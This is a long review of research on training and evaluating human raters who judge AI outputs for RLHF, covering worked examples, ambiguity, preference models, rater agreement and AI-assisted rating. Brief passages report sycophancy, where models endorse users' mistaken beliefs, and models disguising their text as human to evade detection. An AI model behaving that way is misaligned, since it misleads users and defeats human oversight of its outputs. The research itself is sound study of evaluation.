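| Read an expert's solutions to two questions | 61% | $0.20 | 52% | 39% |

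On this measure, only the workers who read expert solutions and those who checked other workers' solutions did reliably better than the untrained group. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Averaged per worker, the gain from expert solutions was 0.42 standard deviations, close to the 0.48 average from mathematics classrooms, even though workers could read the two solutions in about a minute. The 20 cents doesn't include the cost of writing the solutions, but an expert has to write them only once.

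The solutions may have taught workers how hard to try as well as how to search. Workers who had read them spent 9.6 minutes on each test question, compared with 8.3 for untrained workers and under 7 for those who had practised. They also rated the training higher for helping them understand the task (4.08 out of 5) than for improving their search ability (3.25). A rater might similarly learn how much effort to make from a worked example in which the trusted judge looks up a claim before giving a verdict.

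Solving a question and then seeing an expert's solution is the closest equivalent to the usual practice items in onboarding, and it produced the smallest gain of the four kinds of training. Doroudi and colleagues looked at the workers' mistakes to find out why. Most of the questions had several parts, and people often stopped too early. For example, a worker asked which river runs through a novelist's birthplace might name the town. Workers trained this way were the least likely to stop early. On an easy question where stopping early was one of the few traps, they scored 84%, against 67% for untrained workers. But on the one question without that trap, they scored 26%, against 43% for untrained workers.

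The researchers suspect that people who have just tried a question read the expert's solution only to find their mistakes, and don't study the method. Workers who got the practice questions right may also have decided that they were already good enough. Both explanations came after the results, and the experiment didn't test them. Still, a trainer could easily ask trainees how the expert's approach differed from their own. Feedback did help the newly trained essay raters in Attali's experiments, so it may work better after some initial teaching than as the first lesson.

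### Who stayed to take the test

These accuracy figures cover only the workers who reached the test. About half of the untrained workers and half of those who read expert solutions did, so the comparison between them is fairly safe, though different kinds of people may have left each group. Some workers quit when they met a hard question, and others quit on seeing that they had to read two long solutions first.

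Only about a quarter of the workers in each practice group reached the test, which makes their scores much harder to interpret. Suppose half of all recruits are 60% accurate, the other half are 40% accurate, and practice teaches them nothing. If 19 out of 100 finish, and 14 of those come from the better half, the finishers will average about 55%. That is five points above the true average, roughly the advantage that extra practice seemed to give. The bias could also run the other way, if the best workers left for tasks that paid more. The experiment therefore can't show whether practice helped. Comparing the two practice groups with each other is fairer, since they lost workers at almost the same rate, and that comparison shows no visible improvement from the expert's solutions.

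A company that uses crowd workers would also care about dropout itself. For every 100 workers who started, those who finished gave about 118 correct test answers after reading expert solutions, 94 with no training, 81 after checking other workers' solutions, and 50 to 52 after practising. Raters with a contract for several months are less likely to quit over a twenty-minute exercise, so this advantage of worked examples would shrink for them.

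### Learning from other workers' answers

Doroudi and colleagues looked for ordinary workers' solutions that could replace expert examples, since some companies have no expert to write them. Workers learned about as much from checking a wrong solution as from checking a right one. Only the length of the solution's notes predicted how well they did afterwards, with a correlation of 0.46. In a second experiment, workers who checked a short solution and then a long one scored 59% on the test, the same as those who read the expert's solutions. Those who checked random solutions scored 57%.

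Doroudi and colleagues also claim that other workers' solutions can teach better than an expert's, but their evidence is a subgroup of 34 workers picked out afterwards. These workers had happened to check a medium-length solution and then a very long one, and they scored 69%. Researchers can divide a group in many ways after seeing the data, and one small subgroup will often do well by luck. The main comparison supports only the weaker claim that long solutions from other workers may teach about as well as expert ones. Length was probably a proxy for thoroughness, so a company that picked its raters' longest explanations as examples might just get padding.

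In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill (2019) tested the idea on a task closer to rating: writing reviews that compared two similar products. Seeing one or two random reviews by other workers made no significant difference. Seeing good reviews helped on a similar task, though some helped more than others. The best raters' explanations may therefore not be the best teaching material, and a company would do well to test several on trainees before choosing a set.

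### Which examples to show

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, compared random examples with ambiguous ones. Workers were asked "Is there a dog in this image?", which is harder to answer when the image shows a wolf, a statue or a robot dog. The researchers first had workers search the web for pictures that the instructions didn't settle. They then decided the correct answers for some of these pictures and added them to the instructions for new workers. The searchers found cases that the researchers had missed, including a Chihuahua labeled "toy dog", a real term for small breeds, and a photograph of the television bounty hunter known as Dog.

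New workers then labelled pictures for six versions of the task. Averaged over the six, accuracy was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 86% with ambiguous pictures as examples. It reached 89% when workers saw only short descriptions of the ambiguous cases, and adding the pictures to the descriptions didn't raise it further.

The gains were largest when the researchers wanted something unexpected. In one version, wolves and foxes counted as dogs, but toys, statues and robots did not. Workers were right about robot dogs 26% of the time with random examples and every time with ambiguous pictures. Those shown ambiguous pictures were also always right about stuffed toys, although none of their examples showed one. Wolves and foxes remained harder, at 44% with pictures and 74% with descriptions. Pooling answers could not have replaced the better examples, because with random ones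 the majority of nine workers was wrong on the ambiguous pictures.

Only nine people judged each picture, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test also used the same kinds of pictures that the ambiguous examples had shown workers how to label. Workers were mostly learning what the researchers wanted, since they couldn't have worked out from knowledge of animals that a wolf counts as a dog. Ambiguous examples should therefore help a rater who doesn't know how the company classifies borderline cases more than one who can't tell that a medical claim is false.

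A company can match examples to each item instead of giving everyone the same set. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to highlight the words in medical studies that describe the patients, the treatments or the outcomes. For each new sentence, a program showed workers the three most similar sentences from a set of 1,636 that experts had already marked. These workers' agreement with the experts averaged a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only a fixed set of examples. When the researchers pooled three workers' labels by majority vote, the gap was widest for outcomes (0.69 against 0.35).

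Part of that gap may come from differences between the studies rather than from the examples. The researchers took the comparison figures from an earlier study, which used a different screen and had 403 workers, compared with 26 in their own. They also measured performance while the examples were in view, so nobody knows whether the workers learned anything that would last without them. That matters less if the examples can stay on the screen.

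Examples matched only by topic could mislead raters. Two responses can differ by a few words and still deserve different verdicts, so a rater who copied the verdict from the most similar example would sometimes be wrong. Showing the reason for each verdict and, where possible, one similar response that passed and one that failed would be safer.

### Quizzes and goals

Examples don't help workers who skim them. In pilot studies for *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), many workers rushed through the training and misunderstood the rules for deciding whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place. The rules are subtle, and a national official, for example, counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. Screening workers with gold items didn't solve the problem, because it didn't teach them anything.

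The researchers switched to gated training, in which workers had two attempts to pass a six-question quiz before they could start. Each new rule came with a question and immediate feedback. Workers also practised choosing the best reason for an answer from a list, and were told what was wrong with the other reasons. This exercise would suit raters, because it can reveal when someone reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. Each rule had a short name, and workers used these names in 70% of their later discussions.

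However, Chen and colleagues never compared gated training with ordinary training. The gains they measured came later, when workers who disagreed argued with each other in a text chat. This raised their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who only read a counter-argument. Each discussion took almost four minutes of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading. Workers who had argued scored 73.9% on new questions that they answered alone, against 66.7% for those who had neither argued nor read counter-arguments, but this difference could be due to chance. For now, the case for gated training rests mainly on common sense and the researchers' experience in the pilots.

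Trainers might also try to motivate people by giving them a goal. Rechkemmer and Yin (2020), in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting*, tested this with 659 workers, who took lessons on nutrition and judged which of two meals contained more fat, fibre, protein or carbohydrate. The task is much like comparing a preference pair, except that every question has a right answer. Before the lessons, workers in six groups were given or set themselves a goal: a test score, something to learn, or a number of practice questions. A seventh group had no goal.

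Workers with a learning goal found the lessons more helpful than workers with other goals. But all seven groups improved by similar amounts during training and had similar accuracy two days and a week later. A company that judges its course by a satisfaction survey could easily choose the wrong version. Goals may matter more in jobs where pay or future work depends on accuracy, which was not the case here.

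Workers who did at least half of the ten optional practice questions learned more and scored higher later. But when the researchers told some workers to aim for at least nine, those workers practised more without getting better results. Keen workers may both practise more and learn more, or workers who practise to meet a target may not pay much attention. A company whose best raters did the most practice therefore can't conclude that compulsory practice would improve the others.

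### Learning to spot machine-written text

An early attempt to train people on the output of language models had disappointing results. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers tried three brief courses with 1,170 new workers:

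| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice passages, with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three pairs of passages, one human and one machine, with answers and explanations | 53% |

Only the single practice passages reliably improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was not reliable within any one kind of text. These workers did give more sensible reasons for their answers. Half of the reasons concerned the content of the passage, up from a quarter, and fewer concerned style and grammar. But the share of answers they marked "definitely" rose from about 50% to 65%, while their accuracy rose by only five percentage points. A short course can therefore make raters more confident without making them much more accurate, which is a particular risk if the company relies on them to pass on the items they are unsure about.

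Much longer experience seems to make a bigger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested five people who regularly used AI for work such as editing and copywriting. They had no training or feedback on the task, which was to tell machine-written articles from human ones, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing were close to guessing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5.

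This doesn't prove that the experience caused the skill. The researchers first tested five people, found one expert who stood out, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to that expert's. People who edit for a living may have been unusually careful readers before they used a chatbot. To test the effect of experience, researchers would have to randomly assign some beginners to spend weeks working with AI text.

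The skill could also fail suddenly. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds. When the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, that expert caught 17%, and then none when the model had instructions to make its writing seem human. The expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, but the majority vote hardly changed because the others didn't share this habit. The models in this study date from 2024, and today's raters would probably need different clues. A company needs to retest individual raters when the model changes, even if the majority vote still looks accurate.

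Writing the clues down may not be enough to pass the skill on. Russell and colleagues turned the experts' explanations into a guide and gave it to language models, which still missed nearly all of the disguised articles. Human trainees might use such a guide better, but the study didn't test that.

### Training people to fit a preference model

The closest test on preference labels is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements. Developers who use it have to assume a preference model, which describes how people arrive at their preferences. The researchers tried to make people's preferences fit such a model, whereas developers usually look for a model that fits people better.

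Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves from the destination. On path A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On path B, it drives three moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

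Under the partial return model, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Path A has −3 + 1 = −2 points and path B has −3, so people should prefer A. Under the regret model, people prefer the path that least reduces the best possible final total. At the start, that total is 50 − 10 = 40. After path B, the vehicle is seven moves from the goal and can still finish with −3 + 50 − 7 = 40, so path B's regret is 0. After path A, the vehicle is 13 moves away and can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 13 = 35, so path A's regret is 5 and people should prefer B.

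Both models then convert the difference into a probability with the same kind of formula as Bradley and Terry's. With these numbers, A has a 73% chance of being chosen under partial return and less than 1% under regret. If people choose by regret but the developer's program assumes partial return, the program will treat their choices as turning down a coin on a path of the same length, and may estimate that coins have negative value to them.

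Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of changing people's choices:

1. They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number.
2. They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, went through a detailed example, and gave them practice with feedback.
3. They changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

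This table compares each group's choices with those of people who had no such help:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Small, possibly chance |

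A company couldn't normally use the first method, because it would need to know what people value before asking them. Training is more practical, but its effect did not always carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game at the same time was too much for people, and those participants did report more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well. Rewording the question takes by far the least effort, but in a version of the game with random events, a question meant to steer people towards a third model clearly pushed them towards the regret model instead.

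The training and rewording groups were very small. The statistical tests also compared individual labels, and each person gave dozens, so the evidence from ten people looks stronger than it is.

Better-fitting labels usually, but not always, helped the program learn what the points were worth. In the original game, the rewards learned from people trained in partial return were worse than those learned from untrained people, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards. The researchers think partial return labels allowed too many possible explanations. So a company could change its raters' judgements as intended and still end up with a worse model.

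None of the participants rated a chatbot. The difference between these preference models mostly disappears when a rater compares two single responses. It would matter more for long coding sessions, where one session may pass a test quickly but leave the program hard to fix, while another makes slower but sounder progress.

### Correcting labels or replacing preferences

A company that trains people in this way might be correcting their labels or replacing their preferences with its own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their training only corrects labels. In their view, it changes how people turn their underlying values into a choice, but not the values themselves. Someone who wants the parcel delivered might still choose path A if they think the question is about points earned so far. Explaining the question would then help the developer understand what that person wants.

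The experiments can't confirm that the training leaves people's values unchanged, because the researchers told participants what coins and deliveries were worth instead of letting them use their own preferences. But someone comparing two replies about a quarrel with their sister has their own view of what matters. If a company taught this person to choose the reply that would make them feel better immediately, they might give a lower rating to the reply they believe would mend the relationship. The company would then get more consistent labels but learn less about what the person wants.

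In the experiment with two games, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted partial return, so training in partial return moved people away from how they naturally judged. The researchers say a developer might want this, for example because one preference model makes the computation easier. That is a reason to change the labels, but it doesn't make them represent people more accurately.

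The best reply is that annotators' preferences are never free of outside influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system, and that they interpret words like "helpful" differently. They also cite the view that preference labels are more like survey answers than observations of something stable, which fits the inconsistency in existing datasets. If every screen and question influences the answer, a developer may as well choose the influence deliberately.

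This reply is right that no question is perfectly neutral, but some questions are more leading than others. Survey designers try to word questions so that people can say what they think, and they wouldn't defend a leading question by pointing out that all wording has some effect.

Whether training is legitimate depends largely on who has the authority to decide the answer. A company can decide what its own rule on financial advice means, so teaching raters to apply that rule corrects their labels, but it can't decide which of two poems a reader likes better. Many preference pairs involve both kinds of judgement, and for those a company could ask two questions, one about the rule and one about the rater's own view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different preference models. In their lottery example, partial return labels show that people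 would rather win than lose and regret labels show that buying a ticket is a bad decision, so a developer learns more from having both.

A company could also check whether its training overrode raters' preferences by showing trained raters some of their own verdicts a few weeks later and asking whether they still agree. If many disagreed, it probably did. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the training might have changed what raters want as well as how they answer. So the company would also need to ask people who never took the course, such as users who followed one of the two replies and can say how things turned out.

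## How accurate people are when they judge AI outputs, alone and with AI help

AI companies rarely publish how accurate their raters are. Most instead report how much raters agree with each other or with the company's researchers, along with some description of how they chose and trained the raters. The best-known reports don't compare trained raters with a randomly assigned untrained group, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

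### What the first projects found

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that raters choosing the best of four texts matched the researchers' choice only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. Random picks would have matched 25% of the time. OpenAI left most of its quality control to a contractor, Scale AI.

OpenAI supervised raters much more closely in its next project, on summaries of Reddit posts. Before writing instructions for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) compared summaries themselves and argued about their disagreements. The instructions included an example comparison labelled by the researchers. New raters went through paid training, and on some practice pairs they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The company kept raters who were fast enough and agreed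 with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters the cases on which they disagreed. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first rater could reply.

Stiennon's raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion probably exposed some oversights, but some researchers may also have deferred to their colleagues.

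An agreement rate of 73% can come from two fairly accurate raters. If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently, two raters who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of pairs (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16). On the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three such raters should match a researcher's about 79% of the time. Actual agreement with a researcher was fairly close to this, rising from 72% with one rater to 77% with three. Neither figure would reveal a mistake that the raters and the researcher shared.

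Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a stricter process for selecting InstructGPT's raters. They measured how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, aiming for 75% agreement on both. They also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The raters who passed agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

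A company can't assume that a demanding entrance test will give it raters who agree. This doesn't make screening useless, because the test selected people who could recognise offensive content and were sensitive to different groups' preferences, and such people might well disagree more. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Raters who had thoroughly learned the first order would have needed to unlearn it.

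In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They reviewed the roughly 20 crowd workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. In a later check, workers matched the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because workers were free to decide what "helpful" meant.

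### Experts and harder work

*HREF* (2024), which measures how well models follow instructions, screened raters with ten pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart. Fifty people took the test, and the researchers hired 16, all of whom got at least nine pairs right. Their agreement on the real material averaged 67.0% and fell to 59.5% in the hardest of 11 categories. An easy test can screen out inattentive people, but it reveals little about how the others will judge close calls.

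Experienced professionals also disagree when they judge AI outputs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a professional's, on tasks such as legal documents and sales forecasts. OpenAI required the experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They took more than an hour over each comparison and agreed 70.8% of the time.

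Even that figure is generous, because a tie counts as half an agreement with either side. Two graders who guessed at random would score 50% if they never used ties, and 56% if they used all three answers equally often. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that had lost to the human version, and they preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so disagreements between graders will probably matter more as models improve.

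A high agreement rate between evaluators can be misleading when almost every output fails. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The paper reports 94.4% agreement, but the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each failed 97% of projects at random would agree on about 94%.

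The evaluators did open the files, but many failures were easy to see because about 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the evaluators would judge good work. When they compared two AI deliverables and could call a tie, they agreed on 56.9% of comparisons. They chose opposite sides in only 5.9%, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

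Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often on whether work passed or failed as the work got better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a pass rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two evaluators who passed projects at random at that rate would agree only 52% of the time. Scale Labs, which helped to develop the index, lists the original agreement rate of 94.4% on its leaderboard, but evaluating the work is now much harder than it was when the researchers measured that rate.

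This table sets these projects side by side. Percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because some questions allow ties and others don't.

| Project | Task | Raters | Training or selection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Choose the better summary | Contractors | Paid training with feedback and reasons; minimum speed and agreement | 77% with researchers |
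| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank responses to varied requests | About 40 contractors | Four-part screening, onboarding, detailed instructions | 72.6% with each other |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | Same | Contractors | No screening test | 77.3% with each other |
| Bai and colleagues | Choose the more helpful or more harmful reply | Crowd workers | Spot-checks of their writing | About 63% with researchers |
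| *HREF* | Choose the better response | 16 graduates | Guidelines; at least 9 out of 10 on easy pairs | 67.0% with each other |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare professional work | Experienced professionals | Interview, training and quiz | 70.8%, with ties counting half |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Accept or reject a freelance project | Trained workers and subject experts | Training in a fixed procedure | 94.4% |
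| Mazeika and colleagues | Compare two AI deliverables | Same | Same | 56.9%, with ties allowed |

Agreement between raters seems to depend at least as much on the question as on the person answering it. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts agreed on 99.8% of rubric lines, because the lines asked for facts such as a computed value or a required field. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's HealthBench test of medical answers, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of rubric lines, with a kappa of 0.512. A line such as "explains the risk clearly" leaves more room for judgement than one such as "gives a total within 1% of the correct value".

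*JHealthBench-L* also has an agreed set of correct answers, against which the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, where 1 is perfect. These scores may overstate the physicians' accuracy. The sum of the two scores is what one would expect if the adjudicator had sided with one physician in each dispute and accepted every verdict on which they agreed. If so, an item that both physicians got wrong would count as right for both. To avoid this, a company would need a trusted judge to check some of the undisputed items as well.

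### Mistakes that recur

The simplest recurring mistake is not checking facts. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and the workers presumably had little reason to do it. Instruction could help a lot here, for example by showing a rater opening every link, as long as the company gives raters enough time to do the same.

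Length is harder to correct for because longer answers are sometimes better. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that controlling for length cut their best model's lead over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Part of the preference for longer summaries was probably reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT instructed raters to mark down rambling answers, but warnings can make raters overcorrect, as happened when trainers warned people about halo and leniency. Practice on a mix of pairs, with the longer response better in some and worse in others, should work better than a warning.

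A confident tone can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used models to write more and less assertive answers, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people noticed. Flattery has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistaken belief to one that corrected it.

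Training can teach raters to ignore tone, but a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief won't notice the flattery, because the answer will seem correct and pleasant.

Raters may also recognise which company's model wrote a response. The GDPval graders saw no model names, but OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and Grok, a rival model, sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who preferred one model could have favoured its responses. Editing out such clues is easier than training people to ignore them.

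Sometimes the best way to improve ratings is to change the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowd workers judge helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference. Agreement among the workers rose from 61.65% to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and they also agreed more with the researchers. With a single question, each worker had to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness, and they presumably decided differently. Separate questions leave that decision to the company collecting the ratings.

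### Single scores and pairwise choices

Developers generally collect preference pairs because they assume that people compare more reliably than they score. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 people in a graduate computer science course. After an hour of interactive training, each person scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

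Neither scoring responses separately nor choosing between them directly was clearly more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into preferences, so that a 4 and a 2 became a preference for the first response. Two people agreed on 54% of pairs when they scored the responses and 59% when they chose directly. Agreement was almost identical after correcting for chance (kappas of 0.38 and 0.40). Two people preferred opposite responses slightly more often when they chose directly (19% of pairs against 14%), because separate scores more often produced ties.

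The same person gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed within one format. Many of the mismatches involved a tie, but in 12% of cases the person favoured opposite responses. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A company that removes "ambiguous" items may therefore be removing items that are hard to judge only in the format it uses.

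*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites another study in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both people and models. Both results suggest training raters in the format they will use. A course built on scoring single items, like most essay-rater training, may not fully prepare raters to compare pairs.

Even experienced raters may need time to adjust to a new format. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) studied six raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. The raters switched from choosing the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as they liked, on a new screen that could highlight matching words. Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100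 items. The screen and the task changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. All six raters praised the highlighting, although one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, so it is worth checking how raters use a tool as well as asking them about it.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

All these figures rest on the assumption that a rater has a preference to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often false. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have shown that people often form a preference only when asked for one.

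They propose four checks that a rater with a settled view should pass. A company can show the rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or see whether the rater takes a consistent position across related items.

To try the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to having no real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one looked like a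 real but unsettled opinion.

The second check used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The explanations for these cases are uncertain. The researchers inferred that raters had no preference largely because the content was bland, but someone who scores "Hi there!" at both 10 and 100 might just be clicking quickly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Their broader figure for PluriHarms, that 35.7% of ratings on similar prompts were inconsistent, also overstates error. It includes four pairs in which they judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so some difference in their ratings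 was correct.

In the same dataset, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdict too lenient. But someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, however little thought they give it. Consistency may therefore partly reflect a habit of giving high scores, in which case removing inconsistent annotators would make the verdict harsher without making it more accurate.

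Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering improves the resulting models. It may not, since leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model in Stiennon's project. A better first use of the checks would be to find the questions people can't answer consistently and rewrite or drop them. Screening people in advance is unlikely to help, because demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

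Many researchers object that disagreement between raters often reflects a real difference in values, and that a developer who treats it as noise silences minorities. The objection is sound for disagreements that last. If one rater always finds jokes about religion harmful and another never does, both are consistent, and calibration should not make them agree. The repeat checks distinguish such raters from those whose answers change from week to week.

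They can't distinguish a difference in values from a difference in interpretation, though. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently for months. A trainer can tell which kind of difference it is only by asking raters for their reasons, and should then correct their interpretation but not their values.

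### Help from a model

Models now judge many outputs about as well as the people whose verdicts they are meant to predict. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowd workers rate how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the average human score much more closely (an alpha of 0.583) than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.320). Many companies therefore give raters a model's opinion.

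In early studies, AI critiques helped people find more flaws in AI outputs. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a model that critiques code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

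Raters who see an AI critique beside every item may never learn to find flaws alone, much as if a trainer never took away the worked examples. They also have to notice when the critique is wrong, while the trusted judge's notes in a training course are seldom wrong.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues asked 80 crowd workers to check factual claims. Workers who read ChatGPT's explanations were faster than those who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Showing workers arguments on both sides reduced this problem but worked no better overall than the passages.

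Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only the evidence it had found, their trust was better judged. Raters then had to take the last step themselves, much as they do in a completion task. Combining human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was also gave better results than using either alone.

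Experts' approval of a model's verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics and scored answers before they saw a model's scores. Only 40% of the model's scores were within ten percentage points of theirs, yet they rated 96% of its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. Accepting these differences may have been reasonable, since only 46.7% of the experts' own scores were that close to each other. But a company that asked raters only to approve or reject the model's scores would learn of very few of the differences.

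Overall accuracy can barely distinguish a rater who checks a model's verdicts carefully from one who approves them all. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 items. A rater who corrects four of the ten mistakes but overturns three correct verdicts reaches 91% accuracy, while one who approves everything reaches 90%. The company should therefore include gold items on which the model's advice is wrong and report the results for those separately.

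### When the help is taken away

Nobody seems to have tested how months of AI help affect raters' own judgement, but there is evidence from other kinds of learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' input raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

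Adults learning a technical skill had similar trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Some who asked the assistant about concepts did well, but they had chosen to use it that way and may have been keener to learn.

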